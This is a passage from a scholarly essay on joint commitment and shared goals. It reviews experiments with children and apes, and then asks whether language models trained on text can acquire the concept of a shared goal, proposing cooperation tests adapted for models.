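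This is the sixth mark, holding the partner to account. Disappointment about the game can't be the whole explanation, because the game broke down in all three cases. But a complaint about a partner can be hard to tell apart from a complaint about a broken rule. BOLD's examples of protests include "Hey, that's not how the game goes!", which a child could say to anyone playing wrongly. "You said you'd play with me" would be better evidence of a commitment between the two children. Since all the pairs had agreed to play, this study can't show what difference the agreement made. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues made that comparison in 2017 with three- and five-year-olds, who protested when a partner broke a promise but not when there had been no promise.

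### Letting a partner go

On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment ends properly when the partners agree to end it, and it isn't enough for one of them to announce that they're leaving. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, tested whether children understand this. In the study, 144 children, half aged about three and a half and half about five and a half, collected beads for a bracelet with a puppet. The apparatus had big cylinders with ten beads each, which took two players to empty, and small ones with a single bead, which a child could empty alone. The child and the puppet said "okay" to playing together and gave each other a high five.

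Then, while the child was holding up a big cylinder, the puppet left. It left a third of the children without a word. It told another third that it had forgotten something and had to go. It gave the rest the same reason and asked whether that was okay, and the child said yes. The child could carry on with the small cylinders. Afterwards an adult asked the child whether to scold the puppet and whether it deserved a bracelet.

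| | Age | Left silently | Gave notice | Got permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protested | 3½ | 83% | 38% | 8% |
| | 5½ | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Child wanted the puppet scolded | 3½ | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| | 5½ | 75% | 58% | 17% |
| Child thought it deserved a bracelet | 3½ | 67% | 75% | 92% |
| | 5½ | 46% | 50% | 79% |

Good manners could explain the protests, since children objected less when the puppet left more politely, but they explain the later answers much less well. Children wanted a puppet that had given notice scolded about as often as one that had left in silence, and they waited about as long for it to come back. Getting permission made a clear difference to all of these measures. This is close to what Gilbert would predict, although Kachel and colleagues say they don't understand why notice reduced protests at first but made little difference later.

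The protest figures somewhat overstate how well asking permission worked. Six other children refused to let the puppet go, and the researchers excluded them because the test needed a child who had agreed. If we count those refusals as protests, the rate in the permission group rises from 8% to about 15% for the younger children and 21% for the older ones. The younger children still protested much less than when the puppet merely gave notice, but the advantage of asking disappears for the older children.

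The wording of the protests is also weaker evidence than the numbers. Only two protests used normative language, meaning language about what someone should or may do. The researchers also counted as protests remarks like "But I can't do it alone", which a child might just as well say about a broken tool. And some children may have been cross that the puppet was ignoring the adult who had set up the agreement. Kachel and colleagues reply that this should have affected all three groups equally, since the adult never gave the puppet permission to leave.

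The five-year-olds protested less than the three-year-olds overall, although older children might be expected to take commitments more seriously. The researchers guess that five-year-olds have learned that people who leave usually have a reason, and so give them the benefit of the doubt.

Three-year-olds don't seem to be very good at judging a partner's reasons for leaving. In *Should I stay or should I go*, Bonalumi and colleagues (2023) had a partner interrupt a joint activity with 60 three-year-olds, either to do something more fun or to help somebody in distress. The children reacted much the same way in both cases, with some releasing the partner and others protesting. Taken with the elephant game, this suggests that three-year-olds can tell a partner who won't play from one who can't, but may not yet distinguish a good reason for leaving from a selfish one. The two studies aren't directly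 comparable, though, because the children in Bonalumi and colleagues' study made no verbal agreement.

### How much does a three-year-old understand?

Interview studies in the late 1980s placed the understanding of commitment much later, in middle childhood. Those studies largely relied on what children said about characters in stories, whereas the newer ones look at what children do when a partner leaves or tempts them to leave. A child may well treat promises as binding for years before being able to explain what is wrong with breaking one. Language models could easily develop in the opposite order, explaining what is wrong with breaking a promise before treating one as binding, because they learn first from what people have written.

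It is also unclear whether "commitment" is the right word for what three-year-olds have. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, doubt that very young children can have the common knowledge that accounts like Gilbert's require, and describe a simpler *sense* of commitment that requires much less. If a tube takes two people to open, each relies on the other to pull, and a child could feel some pressure to continue just from noticing that somebody is relying on them. Carpenter takes nearly the opposite view, that children already have what joint action requires at around age one.

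The experiments don't settle this, because both sides can accept that toddlers try to bring a partner back and that an agreement makes a difference at age three. The simpler account can explain the effect of an "okay" as a strong signal that someone is relying on you. The bracelet experiment is harder to explain this way, because many children thought the puppet deserved a scolding even when it had given notice, which made clear that nobody needed to rely on it or on the child any longer.

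### Does joint activity teach children what a shared goal is?

The ages fit Tomasello's theory quite well. Children try to bring partners back in their second year, after months of simple joint activities, and show signs of obligation at about three. But between two and three, children's language and self-control also improve, and adults often tell them to keep promises and wait for others. Any of this could help explain why a three-year-old hands over the tool before leaving and a younger child might not. The change could also come mainly from maturation, with practice adding little.

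No experiment can directly test whether children must take part in joint activity to come to treat a shared task as binding, because nobody can raise a group of children without it. The existing experiments compare tasks with and without an agreement, or younger children with older ones, and all of these children have played with other people since infancy. The results show roughly when commitment appears, but not whether it depends on joint activity.

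Gräfenhain and colleagues couldn't test whether time spent with other children made a difference, because nearly all of their participants went to day care or had siblings. In their first study 86% regularly attended day care, and in the second 97% did.

Comparing cultures would help, since the joint activities small children take part in vary a good deal around the world, but the evidence here comes largely from a narrow group. The children in the elephant game were mostly middle-class, White and from one medium-sized German city, and the bracelet study and both puzzle studies also took place in German cities. Bonalumi and colleagues leave open whether children in other cultures would react to a departing partner in the same way. Tomasello is also a co-author of most of the experiments that support his theory, so results from other laboratories would be worth more than another study from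 his group.

Evidence on whether taking part is necessary therefore has to come from less controlled comparisons, such as those involving people who gained access to language late, or apes, which work together without having been taught to express agreement in words.

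## Do apes that cooperate share a goal?

In many wild populations, chimpanzees hunt monkeys in small groups. Monkeys are quicker in the trees, so the hunters have to surround one, each adjusting to the monkey and the other hunters. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, considers this almost certainly the most complex coordination in any nonhuman primate, but he doubts that the hunters share a goal. Each chimpanzee could want the monkey for itself and find the others useful because they block the escape routes.

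Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, thinks that chimpanzees hunting in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast act together, in roughly Bratman's sense. A chimpanzee that drives a monkey towards another hunter may be anticipating the other's part in the hunt, so that their plans mesh, and Kaufmann argues that this doesn't require language. But Kaufmann concedes that it is very controversial whether the hunters coordinate like this or just chase the same monkey at the same time.

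If chimpanzees can hunt together this well without sharing a goal, two language models that work well together may not share one either.

Chimpanzees are often competent partners in the laboratory too. Tomasello describes experiments in which they opened a door to let in a partner they needed, and picked the more effective of two candidates. When a job took two different tools and one chimpanzee had both, most handed their partner the one it needed. Chimpanzees and bonobos also made some effort to stay visible to a partner who had to see what they were doing, and did so less when they were competing. This behaviour meets much of the first three marks of joint activity, but apes could also choose and direct a partner in these ways if they were using it as a tool, without sharing a goal with it.

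### Evidence that the partner is a tool

In 2006, Warneken and colleagues tested three young chimpanzees that people had raised and that knew their human partner well, which should have made cooperating easier. When the partner stopped, the chimpanzees ignored the person and tried to manage alone, roughly as people do when a tool stops working. They also took no interest in the games without a prize. But three animals is a small sample, and these were only about three or four years old, which later experiments suggest may matter.

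Tomasello illustrates missing commitment with an experiment that Greenberg and colleagues published in 2010. Pairs of chimpanzees worked on a task together, and one of them got her reward halfway through. By Tomasello's account, she almost always took it and left, whereas three-and-a-half-year-old children in a matching experiment kept working until their partner had a reward too.

*When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* (Melis and Rossano, 2022) describes another experiment, which varied who would benefit. Chimpanzees knew where a tool was hidden, and a human was looking for it. They pointed to the hiding place if the human was going to use the tool to get food for them, but no longer did so reliably when she wanted to get something for herself. The human and the information she lacked were the same in both cases, so the chimpanzees can't have failed to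 point because they didn't know how.

Chimpanzees also rarely seem to settle on a plan before they act. Researchers have studied this with a stag hunt, a game where two players can each get a small reward (the hare) alone but need each other to get a large one (the stag). A player who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Duguid, Wyman and colleagues had chimpanzees play it with real food (*Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, 2014). In Tomasello's description, each chimpanzee was eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away, and a spring-loaded door locked the raisins away from any chimpanzee that left them.

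When the hare was worth little and the players could easily see each other, both chimpanzees and children got the stag together more than 90% of the time. Usually one chimpanzee simply set off and the other followed. The chimpanzees did worse when the hare was worth more and a barrier made it hard to see each other. They could have called out or gestured over the barrier before giving up their raisins, as children often did, but Tomasello reports that they never did.

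Melis and Rossano point out that the chimpanzees weren't always silent. One that had already reached the stag would sometimes clap, stomp or bang on the grid if its partner was slow to follow. The same thing happened in an earlier version of the game, used in *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game* (Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues, 2011). The timing counts against a joint commitment. On Gilbert's account, the parties express their readiness before they are bound, whereas these chimpanzees took the risk alone and then hurried their partner along.

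*The strategies used by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Duguid, Wyman and colleagues, 2020) describes an even simpler problem. Two players each chose one of four options on a puzzle box, and both got a reward if their choices matched. Some pairs of chimpanzees eventually settled on one option and did well. But Tomasello reports that when the researchers gave these chimpanzees new partners, the new pairs took just as long to succeed. Four-year-old children got quicker with each new partner. Unlike the children, the chimpanzees had apparently learned which option brought a reward rather than how to match a partner.

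The evidence on sharing is weaker. Hamann and colleagues (2011) found that three-year-olds divide a reward more equally if they have worked for it together, while chimpanzees seem to share about as much either way. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, object that joint work did lead to more begging and somewhat more sharing among the chimpanzees, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chimpanzees also mostly beg from animals they are close to, so pairs that an experimenter chose may share less than pairs that chose each other.

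### Apes that go back to a partner

Two captive bonobos, Lisa and Vic, were grooming when they heard a noise some distance away. They both went to investigate, then used looks and gestures to resume grooming in the same roles and on the same body parts. Emilie Genty and colleagues, who recorded this, suggest that each may have been committed to the grooming until both were ready to stop.

Raphaela Heesen and colleagues then interrupted bonobos on purpose, by calling one animal's name or making noises that suggested food was coming. Bonobos were more likely to resume grooming with a partner than to resume grooming or playing alone. Tomasello thinks a simple preference for company explains both results. In the experiments with children that he considers stricter, the child has company in both conditions, but only one condition begins with an agreement.

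Sauciuc and Persson describe two patterns that a liking for company doesn't obviously explain. The ape that interrupts an activity is usually the one to restart it. Apes also signal more when starting or ending an activity with a partner they are less close to, or one of a different rank. If they signalled only because they liked the partner, we might expect them to signal most to their friends. People also take more trouble saying goodbye to an acquaintance than to a sibling. But an ape could have a more selfish reason, since a sudden move next to a dominant animal it barely knows could get it hurt.

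Heesen, Genty and others later tested re-engagement with an object in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*. A human and an ape pulled a garden hose back and forth through the bars, and the ape had to hold back because adult apes are much stronger than people. Then the human let go and stood still for 15 or 30 seconds, facing the ape or turned away.

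| | Tried to restart the game at the first interruption | Tried to restart it, all interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult bonobos | 9 of 13 | 29 of 52 |
| Adult chimpanzees | 3 of 5 | 43 of 58 |
| Infant bonobos | 0 of 5 | 10 of 29 |

Twelve of the 18 adult apes tried to restart the game the first time it stopped. Most used the hose, for example by handing it back or jerking it through the mesh as if playing, and only three used a gesture, call or facial expression. Handing back the hose is arguably better evidence than a gesture, because it fits this particular game and an ape that just wanted the hose could have kept it.

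The infants mostly touched the human, possibly for reasons unrelated to the game. In 21 of their 29 trials, the human was their surrogate mother, who was in the cage with them, and a young bonobo may just want reassurance when its mother goes still or turns away. The infants were two and a half to four and a half years old, about the same age as the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment, so age may partly explain why those chimpanzees behaved differently from the children. The choice of games could also partly explain the difference, since tug-of-war probably suits apes better than a trampoline.

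The experiment had no condition in which a human stood still without having played first, so apes that often ask humans for things might have behaved similarly anyway. Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) made this kind of comparison in a different task, in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* Ten chimpanzees learned to get a grape off a small see-saw. For half, an experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand, and for the other half, a weighted lever fell on it while she looked away. After a hundred trials, she sat still and nothing tipped the see-saw.

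If the chimpanzees she had helped saw her as a partner, they should have tried harder to get her to start again. But when they could reach the see-saw themselves, both groups gestured and called to her at nearly the same rate. When they couldn't reach it, those she had helped did so about 39% more, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The chimpanzees also communicated more after they had pulled at the grape too early, when tipping the see-saw could no longer help. All ten had previously received food from this experimenter, so even the lever group had reason to ask her for some. Two chimpanzees copied her way of tipping the see-saw, both from the group she had helped, but two are too few to support a conclusion.

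Apes behave differently with each other than with people. In *Chimpanzee Coordination and Potential Communication in a Two-touchscreen Turn-taking Game* (Voinov, Call and colleagues, 2020), pairs of chimpanzees passed a target between two screens. Melis and Rossano report that some gestured or made noise when their partner stopped returning it. Tomasello describes a study in which bonobos tried to bring back a human who had stopped playing, but when two bonobos were given the same kind of object, each preferred to play alone. Apes may have learned that humans are unusually responsive.

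### Is sharing a goal uniquely human?

Tomasello's theory is that only humans share goals, and Sauciuc and Persson challenge it point by point. They argue that the differences between ape and human cooperation are gradual, and that the theory compares apes with a rather flattering picture of children. They don't claim that apes cooperate as well as people do.

Their strongest point against the original theory concerns beliefs. Tomasello used to hold that apes can't represent another's false belief. In later experiments, apes watched an actor who didn't see an object being moved, and looked in advance at the place where the actor would wrongly search for it. The apes might just have been following a rule that people look where they last saw a thing. To test this, researchers let some apes discover that a barrier was opaque, and others that a similar-looking one was see-through. The apes then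 watched an actor behind such a barrier, and only those that had learned it was opaque expected the actor to search in the wrong place.

In the newer version of the theory, apes can infer another individual's mental states, but only humans coordinate their perspective with someone else's. Sauciuc and Persson reply that apes have also adjusted the help they gave to what the other person believed, which suggests that the skill isn't only for competition. This is a fair reply, but one can help someone who has a false belief without sharing a goal with them, as when a passer-by tells a stranger that the station is the other way.

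Wouter Wolf and Tomasello tested something closer to sharing. They found that apes stayed nearer to a partner after watching a video together than after watching different ones. In a later version, a human glanced at the ape just as the video began, so that each could see that the other was watching. The glance made no difference to the apes, but children stayed closer to an adult who had glanced at them. Sauciuc and Persson doubt that such signs of joint attention are standard even among humans. They cite a comparison of infants from three human and three chimpanzee settings, in which the two species' ranges of behaviour overlapped.

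The theory's claim that apes are individualists looks too strong when it comes to helping. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports basic forms of helping in chimpanzees. In another experiment, chimpanzees pressed a button more often and for longer when it gave juice to their group than when the juice flowed where nobody could drink it, though the chimpanzee pressing the button got none either way. Chimpanzees do depend more than humans on being asked. Melis and Rossano report that when one chimpanzee needed a tool from another, requests succeeded in 82% of trials, while help came in only 23% of trials without a request.

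The two sides also disagree about calls. Tomasello has treated the noise chimpanzees make during a hunt as general excitement. Sauciuc and Persson cite evidence that chimpanzees give a particular bark mostly before hunts, that those who bark are more likely to join the chase, and that hunts with barking go faster. The barks may be a way of recruiting partners, which the stag hunt chimpanzees failed to do in advance, or keener hunters may simply be noisier and quicker.

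The most important dispute here is over commitment. Tomasello's signs of a joint commitment include staying until the partner has succeeded, protesting when the partner breaks off, and apologising or asking permission before leaving. Sauciuc and Persson object that these signs rely heavily on language and that the criteria have changed. They say that attempts to bring back a partner once counted as evidence of commitment in toddlers, but count only as evidence of a preference now that apes make them too. Their complaint about toddlers seems right, because such attempts can't be enough to show commitment in an 18-month-old if they aren't enough in a bonobo.

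The complaint about language seems only partly right, because an ape doesn't need words to stay until a partner gets her grape. Apes also have ways of protesting, so researchers could check whether they protest more at a partner who breaks off a joint activity than at one who was never part of it. So far, there is fairly good evidence that adult apes sometimes want a particular activity to continue with a partner, but much less that they think the partner owes them anything.

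### Telling a partner from a tool

Kaufmann suggests that chimpanzees may be limited more by what they want than by what they understand. This fits well with a result that Sauciuc and Persson describe, in which chimpanzees preferred to work alone for two pieces of banana but overwhelmingly chose to cooperate when the reward rose to three. A test with only one level of reward could have made them look either solitary or cooperative. So a good test has to change something that should affect how a partner behaves but not how a tool-user does, or the reverse. The ape and child experiments offer five such changes, and each has a version for language models.

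| Change | What someone using the partner as a tool would do | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Make the partner unnecessary | Carry on alone | Give the model access to the whole job when its partner stops |
| Reward one partner early | Leave | Let the model finish its own scored part first |
| Replace the partner with an object | React in the same way | Swap the partner for a script that returns the same results |
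| Bring in a new partner | Repeat whatever worked before | Pair the model with an unfamiliar model or person |
| Add or remove an agreement | Behave the same either way | Run the same job with and without an explicit "let's do this together" |

Tomasello notes that nobody has yet run the test in which the partner is unnecessary on great apes. The agreement test is hard to run on apes because it is unclear what would count as an ape saying "okay". Researchers can easily set up both tests for language models and run them thousands of times, instead of relying on three chimpanzees.

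The test in which one partner gets its reward early is the hardest to adapt to language models. A chimpanzee wants the grape regardless of what the experimenter intends, but a model's "own reward" is usually a score or an instruction that the experimenter has written. If the instruction is to finish part A, a model that stops after part A may just be following it. The instructions would have to leave open whether the model is responsible for its partner's part, and the extra work should use up something the model needs, such as steps for another task.

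A different problem with the agreement test is that the line "we agreed to do this together" also cues the model to the kind of text that usually comes next. If a chimpanzee took leave of its partner only when they had made an agreement, that would be strong evidence of commitment, since chimpanzees haven't read stories in which somebody apologises for leaving. Models are trained on many such stories, so researchers also need to test what a model does when keeping the agreement means giving something up and nothing in the prompt hints at the polite response.

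## Can text teach what children learn by acting together?

Chimpanzees have partners but no stories about partners. A language model fresh from pretraining is in the opposite position. It has processed a vast number of stories about people who help, quit and apologise, and it has never had a partner. One line of argument, put together here from several authors' work, concludes that such a model can't have the concept of a shared goal:

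- Participation: a learner can get the concept of a shared goal only by taking part in joint activity.
- Record: pretraining gives a model a record of other people's joint activity, and no part in any.
- Conclusion: pretraining teaches a model how people talk about shared goals, and not what a shared goal is.

Few people would dispute Record, which more or less describes pretraining. Participation is much more contentious. Tomasello holds that children construct the idea of a shared goal by sharing goals with others, and Participation adds that no learner could acquire the idea any other way. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) likewise stress that infants learn actively from the beginning, through actions adapted to a social world, and they think computational accounts of development must account for this.

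The way children learn something needn't be the only way to learn it. Most people learn what a sister is by having or knowing one, but a child who had never met one could learn it from novels. Nobody can learn the taste of pineapple that way, though. Much of the dispute is about whether understanding a shared goal is more like knowing what a sister is or knowing how pineapple tastes.

Tomasello's own position is also more complicated than Participation. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) argues that learning alone can't explain development, because otherwise children could learn anything at any age. In his view, the capacity to share goals depends on a cognitive architecture that evolved and that matures over the first years of life. This doesn't obviously strengthen the case for language models, which lack both that architecture and the experience.

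### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text isn't enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$. Each pair in $M$ joins an expression $e$ to a communicative intent $i$, something a speaker could use $e$ to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from the words what the speaker wants done. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not the intents.

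In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. (Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!")

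Current assistants give sensible answers to questions like this one, which counts against the prediction that the octopus would fail however long it listened. But these answers don't conclusively refute it, because many current models have also trained on images and tasks, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form. They also concede that a large collection of computer code contains a little more than form, since it includes tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs.

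Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn, which bears directly on Participation. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Bender and Koller infer that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. Yet language models have learned fluent German from text, without interacting with anyone. Fluency may not amount to understanding, but the Dutch children didn't become fluent either, so what children need to learn a language is a poor guide to what models need.

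The octopus is also in a better position to learn about shared goals than about coconuts, which it never sees. Suppose A and B agree to exchange a message every evening, B forgets one evening, A complains, and B apologises. All of this happens on the cable, so the octopus has observed the whole joint activity. Training text contains a lot of this, for example when people plan a trip by email or repair a program together in a public discussion. But the octopus has no role in the activity, because nobody is waiting for its message. That changes when it cuts the cable and A starts to rely on it.

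*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues more cautiously that a model's skill with language may not indicate theory of mind the way a child's does, because people learn language through bodily interaction with others in a shared world and models don't. The paper suggests that the important question may be whether models can take part in genuine communication, which concerns what they do with a partner rather than how they learned.

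### What it takes to predict two movers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained only on text can still pick up the writers' aims. People write because of what they believe and want, so their beliefs and desires leave patterns in the text, and a model that predicts the text well will tend to learn these patterns. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer, or of people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and aims affect what the person writes.

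To show how this could happen, Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. There were three equally common types of author. One believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no label to identify the type. To predict the next statement *x* well, a network has to do something equivalent to this:

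$$p(x \mid \text{article so far}) = \sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p(k \mid \text{article so far})$$

*k* stands for a type of author. For each type, the formula multiplies the probability that such an author would write *x* by the probability, given the article so far, that the author is of that type. If sets A and B are the same size and don't overlap, an author who believes everything writes an A statement half the time. Five A statements in a row therefore raise the odds that the author believes only A, rather than everything, by a factor of 32. A network that missed this would keep giving B statements too much probability, and training would penalise it.

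A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A authors, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

The same pressure exists in ordinary stories. Ana and Ben are movers, and they are carrying a wardrobe downstairs. While Ben was parking the van, the customer told Ana that one of the stairs was loose. Ben is walking backwards, and his foot is just above that stair when Ana speaks. She will probably say something like "Stop, that one's loose!" To predict this for the right reasons, a model has to represent several things:

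- where Ben is, which way he is facing, and what he is about to step on;
- that Ana knows about the stair and Ben doesn't, because he was outside;
- that both of them want the wardrobe in the van, and that neither can manage it without the other.

If Ben had instead heard about the stair and told Ana, her warning would be much less likely, and Ben might say "Mind this one" instead. In an invented example, Ana gives the warning in 90% of stories where Ben doesn't know about the stair and in 10% of stories where he does, and the two kinds of story are equally common. A model that ignores what Ben knows can do no better than give the warning a 50% chance every time, for an average penalty of 0.69 for predicting whether she warns him. A model that keeps track of what he knows can reduce the average to about 0.33.

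The story can also test for obligation. Halfway down, Ben says he has somewhere else to be. If he and Ana had agreed to move the whole flat together, her next line might be "You said you'd stay until we finished". If Ben is a neighbour who was passing and stopped to help, it is more likely to be "Thanks anyway". A model that gets both versions right has to track something like Gilbert's standing, at least well enough to tell who is entitled to complain.

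Prediction may not force a model to represent all this. Stairs, a heavy wardrobe and a man walking backwards make a warning fairly likely whatever Ben knows, so a model could reduce its penalty considerably by learning such cues. Tests of belief tracking therefore change small details of a story, as the loose stair example does. Andreas does not claim that models always infer the right states, and gives examples where they plainly fail.

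Andreas also collects evidence from real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting that unit's value made the network write praise or complaints. Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a full beaker to represent it as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. The evidence about goals is less direct. A model's share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to tell the truth.

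Andreas describes these results as narrow slices of belief and intention, and none involves a goal that two people share. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) comes a little closer, reporting evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms to interpret what speakers mean and to work out what people believe.

If a model can follow Ana and Ben through all these variations, it is hard to see what part of the *concept* it lacks, and Participation would then be false of concepts. But the model would only have represented a goal that Ana and Ben share with each other. Andreas says the encyclopedia network isn't an A-type author, although the right internal state makes it act like one. Similarly, a model may be able to continue Ana's side of the story without sharing a goal with anyone.

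### People who had partners but little language

Some deaf people are in nearly the reverse of a language model's position. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, very few of whom already know a sign language. These children play, eat and do chores with other people from infancy, but may have little access to language for years. If joint activity were enough to teach people about each other's minds, these children should do well on tests of how well they understand what others think.

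Many deaf children from hearing families fail false-belief tests, in which they have to predict what someone with outdated information will do. Begby (2023) reviews this research critically in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*. In a 1995 study by Peterson and Siegal, 65% of these children, aged 8 to 13, failed a test that hearing children usually pass at four or five. In case such children found the questions hard to follow, Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, used pictures of thoughts to keep the wording to a minimum. Children who had learned to sign late still did worse than deaf children with signing parents. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes similar results, in which vocabulary and an understanding of sentences like "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box" predicted success even on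 tests that needed hardly any words.

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s, when the authorities began bringing them together in Managua. The school taught lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, which didn't work, but the children invented their own sign language in the playground. Later groups learned it from the earlier ones and developed it further, adding signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking.

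Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested adults and adolescents from this community. In one test, described by Scientific American, participants saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants then chose between two endings, in which the first boy returns and looks for the toy either under the bed or in its new place. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false belief. Over the two years of the study, those whose language developed also got better at the belief test. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning a language drives this understanding "over and above social experience".

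In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied people with even less access to language. They tested four homesigners, deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never joined a signing community and who communicated with hearing family and friends through gestures of their own. They compared them with six members of the first group of Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing adults who had little or no schooling.

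In one of the belief tests, each participant chose the best of three plates of cookies and then discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. The participant next predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned money for being right. The other test used a matchbox with a key inside, and participants predicted whether a newcomer would match the box with something to light or with a lock.

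| Correct answers | Homesigners | First group of signers | Hearing, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone sees on the other side of a card | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| What a photo shows after the scene has changed | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Which plate a newcomer will choose | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| What a newcomer will match with the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

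The homesigners predicted each time that the newcomer would act on the truth, as if the newcomer already knew about the fake cookies or the key, so they weren't guessing. Five of the six had taken this sort of test about ten years earlier, and another decade of social life hadn't improved their results. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes adult homesigners with more than 25 years of life experience who can take another person's visual perspective but show limited understanding of false beliefs.

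Four homesigners is a very small sample. Half or more of the hearing adults failed each belief test despite having had a language from birth, so language isn't the only thing that matters. Gagne and Coppola mention that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they had no visible way of knowing, and may therefore credit hearing people with too much knowledge. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores, but it criticises the study's methods.

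Begby makes a more basic objection, that the homesigners' failures should make us doubt the false-belief tests. Homesigners make sure the other person is looking before they gesture, repeat or change a gesture the person doesn't understand, and build on what the two of them have already established. Begby argues that people who do this are plainly keeping track of what others know. This seems a good reason not to treat a false-belief score as a measure of someone's whole social understanding. It doesn't explain why the homesigners made the wrong prediction about the cookies when a correct one would have earned them money, but it suggests that people can be capable partners without passing such a test.

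So the evidence only partly supports the text side. It shows that language contributes something that years of joint activity don't supply by themselves, at least for reasoning about false beliefs. But Participation is the view that joint activity is necessary, not that it is enough, and all these people had joint activity throughout. To refute Participation, we would need a learner with plenty of language and no partners, and no human being is like that.

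The language these people lacked was also mostly conversation, which is a joint activity. Begby cites a study in which late-signing deaf children were more proficient in sign language than younger native signers but did worse on false-belief tests. Perhaps they had missed years of early conversation with other people, rather than just exposure to sentences. If so, the result slightly supports Participation, because a model learns from transcripts of conversations it took no part in.

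### Knowing what a shared goal is and wanting one

The argument from missing participation is much easier to assess if we separate the concept of a shared goal from the motive to form such goals with others and stick to them. The concept lets someone recognise a shared goal and work out what it requires. A good con artist has this concept and can tell when the victim has started to rely on the partnership, what would count as letting the victim down, and which apology will keep things going, but has no wish to reach the goal together.

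Andreas's case and the two movers give some reason to think that a learner can get much of the concept from text, but no reason to think that the motive comes with it. The homesigners are almost the opposite case. They clearly want to be understood, since they keep reworking a gesture until somebody understands it, but their results leave it unclear how well they reason about false beliefs.

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) treat the wish to be understood as central to human cooperation. They imagine newborn babies on a desert island, with robots to keep them alive but no adults to talk to, and ask whether the babies would invent a language. A text predictor with no language in its training data certainly wouldn't. One trained on language passes the tradition on "admirably", but it doesn't want to be understood enough to invent a language. The closest real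 cases are deaf children who make up their own signs, although, as Fernando and colleagues acknowledge, those children can watch other people using language.

This claim is about motive, and it seems right about pretraining, because nothing in the objective depends on whether a reader understands the output. The invention test is a rather odd way to show it, though, since a learner could want to invent a language and fail because it lacks the ability.

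Fernando and colleagues also tried to build such a drive. In their simulation, two agents move along a circular track and get a signal when they cross each other, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", which trails it at a set distance and senses nothing. The agents came to prefer each other's company when they were rewarded for influencing the other agent and being open to its influence, but not when they were rewarded for curiosity alone. The drive also helped them cooperate in tasks where only one of them received an outside reward. The agents had no language and presumably no concept of a partner, so a simple social motive doesn't require much understanding. But the track gives the agents nothing to work on together, so the simulation can't show whether this drive would lead them to share goals.

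The distinction also helps in interpreting an assistant that says "let's fix this together". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's words can be meaningful without any mental states behind them, because the model draws on a language that people have already established. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that, even if this is correct, it doesn't show that the model means anything intentionally. Both points can be true, because the assistant's sentence may express an offer to share a goal in ordinary English without settling whether anything in the assistant inclines it to keep working with the user until the job is done.

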